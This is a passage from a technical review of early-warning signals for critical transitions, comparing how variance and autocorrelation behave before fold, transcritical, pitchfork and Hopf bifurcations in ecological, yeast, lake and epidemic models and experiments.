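Ecologists took up the idea in the 2000s because they wanted warning of sudden collapses. Interest in such warnings goes back at least to 1981, when Gilmore wrote of "catastrophe flags", as Kéfi and colleagues note.

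Carpenter and Brock (2006), in *Rising variance*, simulated a lake that turns murky as phosphorus accumulates. Nutrient inputs to lakes always fluctuate, so it was not obvious that the extra variability from an approaching shift could be detected. They fitted a simple time-series model to the phosphorus in the water and measured how widely the actual values scattered around its predictions. The standard deviation of this scatter rose about a decade before the shift, and the method needed no detailed knowledge of how the lake works. However, the simulated lake was already known to be heading for a shift.

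Van Nes and Scheffer studied recovery rates in six ecological models, three with a fold and three with a transcritical bifurcation. In such models, a transcritical bifurcation usually means that a species dies out. Their title refers to an indicator of a "catastrophic shift", but they warn in the appendix that slower recovery does not necessarily mean a switch to another state. They list Hopf, pitchfork and non-catastrophic transcritical bifurcations as other possible causes, and add that recovery can slow without any bifurcation when a system only becomes more sensitive to its conditions.

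*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009), the review that made these signals widely known, derives rising variance from a model in which one random kick arrives per time interval Δt. If a = exp(−kΔt) is the fraction of a deviation that survives the interval, the variance is σ²/(1 − a²). For slow recovery, 1 − a² is close to 2kΔt, so the variance again grows as 1/k. Scheffer and colleagues started from the fold but stated that slowing down also precedes Hopf and other bifurcations. At the time, the empirical proof of slowing at bifurcations came from controlled experiments with lasers and neurons, and they regarded the signals in climate records and ecosystems as emerging results.

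They also wrote that the same signals may occur, less markedly, near a threshold that is not catastrophic, such as a smooth but steep response to changing conditions. The imperfect pitchfork has this kind of response, and its recovery rate falls to a minimum and then rises. "Less markedly" is correct for that case, but it would be wrong for an exact transcritical or pitchfork bifurcation, where the variance grows faster than it does before a fold.

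The caveats had been published by 2009, but many researchers worked as if every threshold were a fold. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) reports that the foundational studies often assumed a saddle-node (fold) bifurcation without saying so, and looked for its patterns.

### Recovery rate and variance for each type

Under weak additive noise, the variance around a stable equilibrium is σ²/(2k), where k is the recovery rate of the normal form. Near a fold, k is 2√μ and the variance is σ²/(4√μ). On both sides of a transcritical bifurcation, and before either kind of pitchfork, k is |μ| and the variance is σ²/(2|μ|). After a supercritical pitchfork, k is 2μ, so the system recovers twice as fast as it did at the same distance before the transition, and its variance is σ²/(4μ).

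For the Hopf bifurcation, suppose independent noise of strength σ acts on each of the two variables that make up z. Over a short time dt, recovery multiplies the squared distance |z|² by 1 − 2|μ|dt, and the noise adds 2σ²dt on average. Rotation does not change |z|, so it drops out. Setting loss equal to gain gives a mean squared distance of σ²/|μ|. Each variable contributes half of this, so its variance is σ²/(2|μ|), the same as before a pitchfork. Autocorrelation near a Hopf bifurcation also depends on how far z rotates between measurements.

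In the table, d stands for the distance |μ| from the bifurcation, and the last three columns use σ = 0.0001.

| Type | Recovery rate | Variance | Variance at d = 1 | Variance at d = 0.01 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 2√d | σ²/(4√d) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10-fold |
| Transcritical | d | σ²/(2d) | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100-fold |
| Pitchfork, before | d | σ²/(2d) | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100-fold |
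| Supercritical pitchfork, after | 2d | σ²/(4d) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100-fold |
| Hopf, each variable, before | d | σ²/(2d) | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100-fold |

The absolute values are not comparable between rows because, unlike the growth factors, they depend on the units of the normal forms.

Kuehn introduced the name "recovery exponent" for the power of |μ| in the recovery rate. The exponent is 1/2 for the fold and 1 for the Hopf, transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations. He calls the result almost entirely obvious to a mathematician but notes that people who apply the theory often ignore it.

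In the follow-up paper, Kuehn proved the matching laws for the variance. They hold for any system that reduces to one of these normal forms, provided that the noise is weak and the control parameter drifts much more slowly than the system recovers. With constant noise, the variance grows as |μ|^(−1/2) at a fold and as |μ|^(−1) at the other three. If the noise weakens as μ approaches zero, the variance may not grow. Near a Hopf bifurcation, the rotation spreads noise between the two variables. If noise acts on only one of them and ω = 1, the formulas give variances of 2.52σ² and 2.48σ² at μ = −0.1, so an observer could measure either variable. The covariance between the two stays bounded and tends to zero if the noise on both is equally strong.

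Kuehn checked the laws in several models, including a simple model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation that has a fold at a freshwater flux of 0.964. He simulated a slow decline in the flux μ, estimated the variance in several ways, and fitted a curve proportional to 1/√(μ − μ_c), leaving the threshold μ_c free. The fits put the threshold between 0.92 and 0.95, slightly beyond the fold, as expected, because the drifting system jumps with a delay. Kuehn chose a square-root law because he knew the model had a fold, so the result supports the law but does not show that the bifurcation type could have been inferred from the data.

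Another test simulated an epidemic on a network of 100,000 people and a million social links, in which healthy people drop their links to infected ones. The disease spreads once the probability of transmission along a link exceeds 0.0201, where the model has a transcritical bifurcation. Over 1,000 runs, the variance in the number of links between healthy people grew roughly as the inverse of the distance to the threshold, matching the law. The share of infected people gave no useful warning. A share cannot be negative, so Kuehn had to reset any simulated value that fell below zero, which puts the simulation outside the conditions of his theorem.

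### Where the linear formulas stop working

Close to the bifurcation, the x² or x³ terms that the linear equation omits are no longer negligible. Surovyatkina (2005), in *Prebifurcation noise amplification and noise-dependent hysteresis as indicators of bifurcations*, estimates the largest possible variance by applying linear theory up to the point where the non-linear term is as large as the linear one.

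The next table applies this test to the worked example with σ = 0.0001. The typical deviation is the square root of the variance at |μ| = 0.01; for the Hopf bifurcation, it is the root mean square of the radius. The last column gives the distance from the bifurcation at which the two terms are equal for a typical deviation.

| Type | Typical deviation | Distance to the unstable state | Linear theory fails at |
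|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | 0.00016 | 0.2 | 0.0000007 |
| Transcritical | 0.00071 | 0.01 | 0.0017 |
| Subcritical pitchfork | 0.00071 | 0.1 | 0.00007 |
| Supercritical pitchfork | 0.00071 | none | 0.00007 |
| Subcritical Hopf | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

At |μ| = 0.01 the linear formulas are reliable for all of them. The transcritical case has the smallest margin, with an unstable state only 14 typical deviations away and a non-linear term about 7% of the linear one. For the supercritical pitchfork at μ = 0, an exact calculation gives a variance of about 0.48σ, or 4.8 × 10⁻⁵. Surovyatkina's method gives 7.1 × 10⁻⁵, the right order of magnitude.

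Noise can also carry a system over the edge of its basin before the bifurcation. In the landscape picture, the height H of the hilltop above the valley is (4/3)μ^(3/2) for a fold and |μ|³/6 for a transcritical bifurcation, and the typical escape time grows as exp(2H/σ²). At |μ| = 0.01 and σ = 0.0001, the exponent is about 270,000 for the fold and 33 for the transcritical, so neither system escapes in any reasonable time. With σ ten times larger, the exponent is still about 2,700 for the fold but only 0.33 for the transcritical, so a transcritical system whose state can take either sign would escape almost at once.

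Because μ keeps moving, the system may reach the bifurcation before a rare escape has time to happen. Kuehn reviews results that compare the noise level σ with the drift speed ε of μ. Early jumps at a fold become likely when σ is well above √ε, and for transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations he expects the threshold to be near the smaller value ε^(3/4). He simulated 1,000 paths of each type with σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02. These settings give thresholds of 0.14 for the fold and 0.05 for the other two, so he expected few early jumps at the fold but many at the other two. The variance rose as predicted in all three cases until the paths came very close to the bifurcation.

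Drift also makes the variance lag behind the value its formula gives, because fluctuations need time to grow. If |μ| falls from 1 at a speed of 0.0001, then by |μ| = 0.01 the variance before a transcritical, pitchfork or Hopf bifurcation is about 24% below the value in the table, so it has grown 76-fold instead of a hundredfold. Kuehn worked out a series of corrections for the fold. With the signs adapted to a system that approaches the fold, they give a shortfall of about 3%. The lag is smaller because a system near a fold recovers faster at the same |μ|.

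### A later signal before the fold

At the same relative distance in μ, variance grows less before a fold than before the other types, although the fold is the type that ends in a jump whenever the next stable state is far away. Suppose μ moves at a steady speed and would reach the bifurcation in 100 years. Before a transcritical, pitchfork or Hopf bifurcation, the variance has doubled after 50 years and grown tenfold after 90. Before a fold, it has doubled after 75 years and grown tenfold after 99. An alarm set to a doubling would leave 25 years to act before a fold and 50 before a harmless supercritical pitchfork.

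This disadvantage comes entirely from the way the equilibria move. Scheffer and colleagues illustrate slowing before a catastrophic bifurcation with the equation x′ = c(x − a)(x − b), whose two equilibria cross in a transcritical bifurcation at a = b. The recovery rate is c times the distance between them. The same rule holds for the fold, because x′ = μ − x² equals −(x − √μ)(x + √μ), and its recovery rate of 2√μ is the distance between its two equilibria. For a given distance to the unstable state, the fold and the transcritical bifurcation therefore have the same recovery rate and the same variance. At a fold, however, the two equilibria stay far apart until late and then converge quickly. At μ = 0.01 they are still a tenth as far apart as at μ = 1, compared with a hundredth for the transcritical.

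Subcritical pitchfork and subcritical Hopf bifurcations end in a jump, as folds do, but their variance grows as fast as in the supercritical forms, which don't. Weak variance growth is therefore not a general feature of bifurcations that end in a jump.

Kuehn suggests that the different exponents should make it possible to tell a fold from a transcritical or pitchfork bifurcation in advance. This works in principle, but an analyst rarely knows how far away the bifurcation is. Suppose the variance doubles while a control parameter moves by 0.75 units. A fold that started 1 unit away would produce this doubling, as would a transcritical bifurcation that started 1.5 units away. Halfway through, the variance has grown by a factor of 1.26 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. The difference is about 5%, and it takes about 800 independent measurements at that point to reduce the sampling error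 of the variance to the same size. Yet the remaining distance is 0.25 units if the bifurcation is a fold and 0.75 if it is transcritical.

### Two pitchforks with the same signals

Supercritical and subcritical pitchforks have the same exponents. Before the transition, both have an equilibrium at x = 0 with slope μ, so their linear equation is the same, dx = μx dt + σ dW. Every statistic derived from it is therefore identical, including the recovery rate, variance, autocorrelation and power spectrum. For example, a thin shell about to collapse can give the same readings as a column about to bow gently. Supercritical and subcritical Hopf bifurcations also share a linear equation.

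Asymmetry in the fluctuations doesn't warn of a subcritical pitchfork either. Scheffer and colleagues explain that a system near a fold lingers on the side where the unstable state lies, which skews the distribution of its states. The subcritical pitchfork has an unstable state on each side, and Kuehn confirmed by calculation that the distribution stays symmetric.

The cubic term changes the variance by a fraction of about 3σ²/(2μ²). It lowers the variance in the supercritical case by pulling large deviations back, and raises it in the subcritical case by pushing them outward. With σ = 0.0001 and |μ| = 0.01 the fraction is 0.015%, so the two variances differ by 0.03%. An observer would need more than 20 million independent measurements to reduce the sampling error to that size. The change reaches 10% in each direction only at |μ| ≈ 0.0004, when a system that started at |μ| = 1 has gone 99.96%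 of the way to the bifurcation.

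## The same signals before harmless transitions, 2010 to 2013

Since 1984, theory had allowed for slowing down before gradual transitions, but ecologists had looked for it mostly in models of systems that collapse. Kéfi and colleagues complained that readers broadly misinterpreted this work as showing that slowing down is specific to tipping points. They tested whether it is by measuring variance and autocorrelation before catastrophic and non-catastrophic changes, starting with one model that can produce both.

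### One pasture, three responses

The model was Noy-Meir's grazed pasture, with an adjustable carrying capacity K, the biomass at which ungrazed vegetation stops growing:

dV/dt = V(1 − V/K) − μV²/(V² + 1).

As grazing increases, the pasture collapses at a fold when K = 10, declines sharply but continuously when K = 5.2, and declines smoothly with no bifurcation when K = 2.

Kéfi and colleagues simulated the pasture with additive noise at successive fixed grazing rates. For each rate, they calculated the standard deviation and lag-1 autocorrelation from 200 points of the simulated series. They used the same noise sequence each time, so any difference between rates came from the pasture's dynamics rather than chance.

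The recovery rate follows from the equation. Where growth equals grazing, μ = (1 − V/K)(V + 1/V), and minus the slope of dV/dt at that point is

k = (1 − V² + 2V³/K)/(V² + 1).

Without grazing, V equals K and the recovery rate is 1 in all three pastures. As grazing increases, the recovery rate falls to zero at μ ≈ 2.604 with K = 10, and almost to zero at μ ≈ 1.54 with K = 5.2, which is close to the cusp at K = 3√3 ≈ 5.196. With K = 5.2, the vegetation drops from 2.2 to 1.3 without a jump as the grazing rate rises from 1.53 to 1.55. The standard deviation and autocorrelation both rose in the simulations, which did not surprise Kéfi and colleagues, since a cusp is the limiting case of a fold.

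With K = 2, no grazing rate causes an abrupt change, yet both signals rose here too. The recovery rate falls from 1 to a minimum of 0.5 at μ = 1, then climbs again. By the linear formulas, the fall raises the standard deviation by 41% and, for measurements one time unit apart, the autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.61. An autocorrelation estimated from 200 points has a sampling error of about 0.06, so an analyst would see a clear trend.

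Kéfi and colleagues found a less steep rise in this case than in the other two, but an analyst can use steepness only with something to compare it to. At μ ≈ 1.93, the pasture with K = 10 has the same recovery rate, 0.5, as the pasture with K = 2 at μ = 1, so under the same noise the two would have the same standard deviation and autocorrelation. If grazing then rises by another 35%, the pasture with K = 10 collapses, while the one with K = 2 recovers from disturbances faster than before.

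### Three more models

Kéfi and colleagues added a transcritical, a Hopf and a pitchfork model. The table gives the point of slowest recovery in all six cases, calculated from their equations.

| Case | Condition that changes | Slowest recovery at | Recovery rate there | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold (K = 10) | Grazing rate | 2.604 | 0 | Vegetation jumps from 4.8 to 0.4 |
| Cusp (K = 5.2) | Grazing rate | 1.54 | about 0 | Steep, continuous decline |
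| No bifurcation (K = 2) | Grazing rate | 1.0 | 0.5 | Smooth decline |
| Transcritical | Grazing rate | 1.0 | 0 | Vegetation dwindles to zero |
| Hopf | Carrying capacity | 2.6 | 0 | Vegetation and grazers begin to cycle |
| Pitchfork | Growth rate | 0.32 | 0 | Vegetation settles above or below 5 |

In the transcritical model, the animals never eat their fill, so consumption is μV. The vegetation then settles at 10(1 − μ) and its recovery rate is 1 − μ, so both reach zero at μ = 1. The Hopf model adds grazers that breed and die, and making the pasture richer eventually causes cycles like those of hares and lynx.

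Both signals peaked at the transcritical and Hopf bifurcations. The autocorrelation peak at the Hopf bifurcation depends on frequent sampling. The cycle there takes about 48 time units, so measurements one unit apart are nearly identical. Measurements 24 units apart would fall on opposite sides of the cycle, and their correlation would approach −1.

The pitchfork requires immigration into the vegetation to be exactly 4, which equals the grazing loss at a biomass of 5, because otherwise the two sides are not mirror images. With immigration at 4.1, the recovery rate would fall only to about 0.16 before rising again. Kéfi and colleagues call this bifurcation very uncommon.

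Kéfi and colleagues conclude that a rise in the signals shows that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance, but not whether a catastrophic threshold exists. The signals also do not measure the distance to a transition, because they change gradually and can be interpreted only against a baseline. Kéfi and colleagues go slightly too far in expecting no difference between the fold, transcritical and Hopf cases, since Kuehn's exponent for the fold differs from those for the other two.

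A manager who sees the signals therefore has to choose between paying to prevent a collapse that may not be coming and doing nothing and risking a collapse. Kéfi and colleagues would decide by comparing the costs. They add that the most profitable shared use of an ecosystem often lies very close to its collapse threshold, where a small error is expensive.

### Four experiments on living systems

Between 2010 and 2012, four research groups looked for the signals in living systems. Some knew much better than others which bifurcation their system was approaching.

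Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, exposed laboratory populations of water fleas (*Daphnia*) to worsening conditions until they died out. Four statistical indicators showed the approaching bifurcation up to 110 days (about eight generations) beforehand. Without reference populations for comparison, changes that had begun before the conditions worsened obscured the signals.

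Drake and Griffen's water flea experiment was an early success for warning signals. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, judge that the water fleas probably went through a transcritical bifurcation and that their extinction was not catastrophic, which would make it harmless in the technical sense. This is uncertain because Drake and Griffen did not locate the bifurcation experimentally. If the judgement is right, the experiment is a real example of the transcritical model, in which the same signals appear before a population gradually declines to zero.

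In the largest of the four experiments, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011, *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*) gradually added largemouth bass, a top predator, to a lake full of small plankton-eating fish. The lake had 39 adult bass at the start. The team added 12 in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass then produced about 1,280 young. By August 2010, small-fish numbers, zooplankton biomass and chlorophyll (a measure of algae) resembled those of a neighbouring lake that bass already dominated.

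Carpenter and colleagues calculated the signals from daily chlorophyll readings in a moving 28-day window. In the altered lake, the variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010. For several weeks in each of those summers, the recovery rate was close to zero and the autocorrelation was close to one. The neighbouring lake had the same weather and showed no sign of an outside shock. The signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing, but the change had already begun, so they were not strictly a forecast.

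The type of transition in the lake is unknown. A statistical test rejected linear dynamics in the altered lake but not in its neighbour. All four local bifurcations are non-linear, however, so the test cannot distinguish among them. Carpenter and colleagues treat this uncertainty as an advantage, because the indicators seem to work even when nobody knows the form of the coming shift. But not knowing the type of transition also means that the lake cannot count as evidence for warning before a fold in particular.

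Theory predicts a fold for photosynthetic cyanobacteria. Too much light harms the cells, but a dense population shades itself and can survive light that would kill a sparse one. Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, disturbed such a population at different light levels. Recovery was slower nearer the critical level, over a wide range of conditions. The autocorrelation of the population's small natural fluctuations also rose, but their variance did not. *Anticipating critical transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) lists the experiment among those in which variance gave no signal.

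A later experiment strengthened the case for a fold. Faassen, Veraart and colleagues (2015), in *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population*, found that light-stressed cyanobacteria recovered late when conditions improved, as expected of a system with two stable states. The cells also adapted to bright light, deviated from the model's prediction and avoided extinction.

Only the yeast experiment of Dai and colleagues mapped a fold directly. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell, so they benefit from having neighbours, and per-cell growth is about 40% faster at intermediate density than at low density. Each day, the team moved a small fraction of every culture into fresh medium. At a dilution factor of 750, for example, one cell in 750 is transferred, so dilution acts as a death rate.

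Dai and colleagues started cultures at many densities under eight dilution factors and recorded which survived. All of them survived at a factor of 250. Between 500 and 1,600, dense cultures settled at a stable density and sparse ones died out, and the unstable density was the boundary between the two outcomes. The stable and unstable densities moved closer together as the dilution factor rose, then disappeared together. At higher factors, every culture collapsed.

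The team then followed at least 46 replicate populations for five days at each dilution factor. The standard deviation of population density more than doubled towards the fold, and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose more than fourfold. Both began to rise at a dilution factor of about 1,000. The autocorrelation time, over which fluctuations stay correlated, rose from less than two days to more than a week, with most of the increase at factors above 1,200. Skewness showed no trend, although earlier theory had proposed it as a sign of a nearby fold.

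Together, the experiments show that the signals can precede a fold and probably a transcritical bifurcation too. All four teams pushed their systems towards a transition. None included a system like the pasture with K = 2, which changes steadily and has no bifurcation to reach, so the evidence on how often the signals would rise in such a system still comes from the model.

### Does slow recovery measure resilience?

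The 2012 review *Anticipating critical transitions* states that slowing down is neither a universal warning signal nor specific to an approaching tipping point. Dakos, Scheffer and van Nes worked on both this review and the test by Kéfi and colleagues. In the review, Scheffer and colleagues call slowing down a "broad spectrum" indicator of possible fundamental change, and say that further diagnosis needs other information. They still take it as a sign that a system has lost resilience and that a disturbance could tip it more easily. On this view, the indicators cannot be used to predict a transition, but they can be used to rank situations from resilient to fragile.

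The argument relies on the recovery rate, or engineering resilience, as an estimate of ecological resilience, which affects how easily a system tips. The yeast experiment supports this link. After a one-day shock of 30 grams of salt per litre, populations at low dilution factors recovered, while those at higher factors went extinct. The populations at higher factors were closer to the fold, where recovery was slower.

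But the link requires an unstable state that moves closer as recovery slows. In the pasture with K = 2, any remnant of vegetation grows back, whatever the grazing rate. The vegetated state's recovery rate halves while its basin of attraction stays the same. No unstable state moves closer before a supercritical pitchfork or Hopf bifurcation either. Slow recovery in these systems makes disturbances last longer and accumulate, but it does not make a jump more likely.

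Even where an unstable state exists, the two kinds of resilience need not change together. In the equation x′ = c(x − a)(x − b), the recovery rate is c times the distance between the equilibria, so a cold spell that halves c halves the recovery rate without moving either equilibrium. Scheffer and colleagues mention a drop in temperature as a cause of misleading slowness. The opposite error, in which recovery speeds up while the system becomes easier to tip, is worse. If the distance halves while c triples, for example, recovery becomes 50% faster.

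Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), in *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, looked for such separations in yeast. They drove some populations to collapse by raising the dilution factor 10% a day and others by cutting the sucrose 20% a day. They measured the trend in each signal with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a series that always rises and near 0 for one without a trend. For the coefficient of variation, τ was 0.71 under rising dilution and 0.59 under falling sucrose. For the autocorrelation time, it was 0.27 and 0.09, and neither trend was statistically significant.

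Differences in speed or in distance from the fold could have produced this gap, so Dai and colleagues also measured populations under fixed conditions. They defined resilience as the distance between the stable and unstable densities, or how many cells a population can lose without dying out. For the same loss of resilience, the coefficient of variation rose more under dilution than under sucrose shortage, and salt stress gave intermediate results. Under each driver, recovery slowed as resilience fell, so the signals could rank populations exposed to the same driver by resilience, but the same reading corresponded to different amounts of resilience under different drivers.

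In a model of the same yeast, Dai and colleagues then reduced the carrying capacity and the dilution factor at the same time. Under some combinations, the population recovered faster even as it lost resilience, so the warning signals faded as it neared the fold. They compare this to a wild species whose habitat is breaking up while people hunt it less. Someone with only a record of the animals' numbers could not tell that the usual relation between resilience and recovery speed had reversed.

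The fallback is still useful only for comparing similar systems under the same single pressure, and only if an unstable state exists. Arani, Carpenter and colleagues, again including van Nes and Scheffer, later defended it cautiously, writing that variance and autocorrelation may "sometimes" reveal resilience because they reflect the slope of the basin.

### Clues in the average state

Since the fluctuations do not identify the type of bifurcation, Kéfi and colleagues suggest also looking at the average state. Before a fold, it usually changes too little to notice. Before a transcritical bifurcation, at least one quantity clearly goes to zero. Before a Hopf bifurcation, the system shows damped oscillations. Dai and colleagues similarly suggest that a small population can itself be a warning of a transcritical bifurcation.

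When the recovery rate in the pasture models has dropped to a tenth of its ungrazed value, vegetation has fallen by 90% in the transcritical model and by 47% in the fold model. The difference is a useful clue, but a manager would almost certainly notice the 47% loss too. In the yeast, the coefficient of variation rose about twice as much as the standard deviation, so the average density also roughly halved on the way to the fold.

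The clue is weaker earlier in the decline. When the recovery rate has halved, the vegetation has fallen by 25% in the fold model and by 50% in both the transcritical model and the pasture with K = 2. At that stage, a population heading for extinction looks the same as one that will only thin out.

Oscillations that take longer and longer to die away can signal an approaching Hopf bifurcation. Damped oscillations alone are not enough, because a ball with little friction overshoots the bottom of its valley even when it is not near a Hopf bifurcation. The slowing decay also does not distinguish supercritical from subcritical Hopf bifurcations.

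Other evidence bears more directly on whether a jump is possible. Kéfi and colleagues list abrupt changes in the past, measurements that cluster around two or more separate states, and a known mechanism that can sustain two stable states, such as the yeast's shared digestion of sucrose. All of these require detailed knowledge of the system's history or workings, whereas generic warning signals had been attractive because they could be used without it.

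## When a local bifurcation gives little or no warning

Early-warning signals can give a false alarm by rising before a harmless change. From 2010 onwards, critics of early-warning research also described missed alarms, in which a system collapses while the signals stay flat or fall. The recovery rate k reaches zero at every fold, transcritical, pitchfork and Hopf bifurcation. But an observer measures fluctuations, which also depend on the source of the noise, which variable the observer records, and how often they record it.

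### Noise that fades with the population

The additive-noise laws assume random shocks of constant size, which is unrealistic for a population nearing extinction because it cannot lose more animals than it has. Suppose a population follows x′ = μx − x² and settles at x = μ while μ slowly falls to zero. Its recovery rate is μ, so its variance equals the variance that noise adds per unit time at x = μ, divided by 2μ.

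If births and deaths occur independently among individuals, the noise strength is proportional to the population, σ²x. The variance is then σ²μ/(2μ) = σ²/2 at every μ, because the noise strength and the recovery rate both shrink in proportion to μ. Weather that helps or harms all individuals together changes the population by a random percentage. The noise strength is then σ²x², and the variance is σ²μ/2, which falls to zero at the bifurcation.

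The table shows what happens as μ falls from 1 to 0.1. Relative variation is another name for the coefficient of variation.

| Noise strength | Variance | Change in variance | Change in relative variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ² (additive) | σ²/(2μ) | 10-fold rise | 32-fold rise |
| σ²x | σ²/2 | None | 10-fold rise |
| σ²x² | σ²μ/2 | 10-fold fall | 3.2-fold rise |

The lag-1 autocorrelation is exp(−μΔt) in all three cases, so for measurements one time unit apart it rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Relative variation also rises in all three, but partly because the mean shrinks. Relative variation depends on the recovery rate alone only for σ²x² noise.

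Kuehn discusses an example with σ²x² noise that Arnold and Boxler had solved exactly. The shape of the population distribution changes before the bifurcation: the most common population size is positive while μ is above σ²/2 and close to zero below that value. With σ² = 0.8, the change comes at μ = 0.4, and Kuehn suggests using it as an additional warning sign. He also expects variance to fail as a warning sign where someone controls the system, because a controller who senses an instability may reduce the noise. In his model of buckling, the warning signs depend crucially on the control strategy.

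Fading noise can also hide an approaching fold. Morr, Riechers and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise*, simulated the normal form of a fold while reducing the noise amplitude σ from 0.2 to 0.06, which cuts σ² by a factor of 11. The variance near a fold is σ²/(4√μ), so μ would have to shrink more than 120-fold to keep the variance from falling. In their simulations the variance fell while the autocorrelation rose, so an analyst who requires both to rise would have dismissed the warning.

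### Diseases that disappear and diseases that arrive

In models of infection, noise can either cancel a warning signal or amplify it. O'Regan and Drake (2013), in *Theory of early warning signals of disease emergence and leading indicators*, studied models in which vaccination uptake changes slowly. The basic reproduction number R₀ is the number of people one case infects when everybody is susceptible. In the model of an infection that leaves no immunity, R₀ = β/γ, and the transcritical bifurcation is at R₀ = 1.

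Consider elimination first. In a population of N people, infections and recoveries are separate chance events, and at equilibrium each occurs at a rate of γN(1 − 1/R₀). Together they add variance at twice this rate. The recovery rate of the system is γ(R₀ − 1), and dividing by twice that gives

variance of the number infected = N/R₀.

Southall, Brett and colleagues (2021) give the same result for the infected share in *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*. In a population of one million, an R₀ of 2 means an average of 500,000 infected people, with a standard deviation of 707. At an R₀ of 1.01, the average is about 9,900 and the standard deviation is 995. The standard deviation is only 41% higher, but relative to the average it has grown 71-fold, from 0.14% to 10%.

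Disease emergence is the same transcritical bifurcation approached from below R₀ = 1. Zero infections is an absorbing state, which the system cannot leave without an infection from outside, so case counts in an uninfected population do not fluctuate. As transmission becomes easier, the system would return to zero more slowly after an introduction, but this slowing cannot be detected in a record that contains only zeros.

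O'Regan and Drake therefore included occasional infections from outside. If ν cases arrive per day, the number infected has a mean of (ν/γ)/(1 − R₀) and a variance of (ν/γ)/(1 − R₀)². Suppose an infection lasts ten days and one case arrives every hundred days. As R₀ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the mean rises from 0.2 to 1 and the variance from 0.4 to 10. The variance grows faster than under additive noise because each imported case starts a longer chain of infections, which adds its own noise. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) stays at 3.2. Southall and colleagues also report that it stays flat before emergence but rises before elimination, so an indicator that works for elimination can be useless for emergence. The rising mean can also be a signal, and *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data* includes it among ten candidate indicators.

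In simulations, O'Regan and Drake found that indicators of elimination were highly predictive, while the approach to emergence was much harder to detect. The formulas above suggest the opposite, at least for variance. A likely reason for the difference is that so few people are infected before emergence. In the example, nobody is infected on 87% of days at R₀ = 0.5 and 77% at R₀ = 0.9, so the variance depends on a few rare clusters. *Forecasting infectious disease emergence subject to seasonal forcing* notes that variance was still the best predictor in O'Regan and Drake's models, and finds that slowing also occurs before emergence when transmission varies with the seasons.

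Crossing the threshold may not have a visible effect immediately either. Just above it, most imported cases still fail to start an epidemic. Each one starts an epidemic with probability 1 − 1/R₀, or 9% at R₀ = 1.1, so with one import every hundred days the average wait is about three years. Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016), in *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*, warn that a lack of outbreaks despite repeated introductions does not prove that R₀ is below 1.

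### Oscillations and the sampling interval

Before a Hopf bifurcation, a disturbance rotates around the equilibrium as it decays. Over an interval Δt it shrinks by a factor of exp(−|μ|Δt) and turns through an angle of ωΔt. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the two variables of the normal form are uncorrelated, and only the part of the disturbance that still points along the measured variable contributes to its correlation. This gives

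lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−|μ|Δt)·cos(ωΔt).

At the bifurcation this equals cos(ωΔt), which can be any value from −1 to 1. For a cycle of 12 months, the formula gives the following values as |μ| falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per month:

| Time between measurements | Autocorrelation at 0.1 | Autocorrelation at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 3 months | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | −0.55 | −0.94 |
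| 12 months | 0.30 | 0.89 |

For a 12-month cycle, quarterly measurements give no signal in the autocorrelation, and half-yearly ones give a falling trend. Monthly measurements can also mislead if the cycle speeds up. For example, if the period shortens from 12 to 8 months over the same range, the monthly autocorrelation drops from 0.78 to 0.70. Variance avoids this problem because rotation does not change it. An analyst can also compare measurements a full cycle apart if the record is long enough to reveal the cycle.

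### The wrong variable

In a system with several variables, usually only one combination of them slows down near a fold. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, showed how easily an observer can miss it. Their main model follows juvenile prey J, adult prey A and predators P, which eat only adults:

J′ = A − J/(1 + J²) − 0.05J

A′ = J/(1 + J²) − AP − 0.1A

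P′ = AP − mP

The term J/(1 + J²) is the rate at which juveniles mature, which drops when they are crowded. The predators collapse at a fold when their death rate m rises to about 0.553.

Boerlijst and colleagues raised m in steps of 0.001, simulated 60,000 time units at each step, and varied the death rates at random. Relative variation in the adults and predators gave no warning, whichever death rates they disturbed. The juveniles gave a warning when noise affected them alone or affected all three groups independently. No group gave a warning when noise affected only the adults or affected all three groups in synchrony. With noise in the adults alone, the autocorrelation of all three groups fell.

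These results follow from the model's matrix of slopes. At the fold, the eigenvector with zero recovery rate combines a change in the juveniles with an opposite change, 9% as large, in the predators. The adults do not change, because the predators are in balance only when A = m. Slowing therefore adds less than 1% as much variance to the predators as to the juveniles, even though it is the predators that collapse.

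The same matrix determines how strongly each disturbance pushes the system along the slow direction. In relative units, the push is 1.12 from noise in the juvenile death rate, 1 in the opposite direction from noise in the predator death rate, and zero from noise in the adult death rate. If a harsh season raises all three death rates together, the pushes almost cancel, leaving 0.12. The resulting variance is about 1% of what noise in the juvenile death rate alone would produce.

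Boerlijst and colleagues accept that slowing down is universal at folds but reject the claim that measured populations will always show it. Warning signs were still absent when the noise had long-lasting correlations, and a more detailed model that tracks body size also collapsed without warning. They also point out that surveys of exploited fish stocks often count only the older fish, and such surveys would miss a signal among juveniles.

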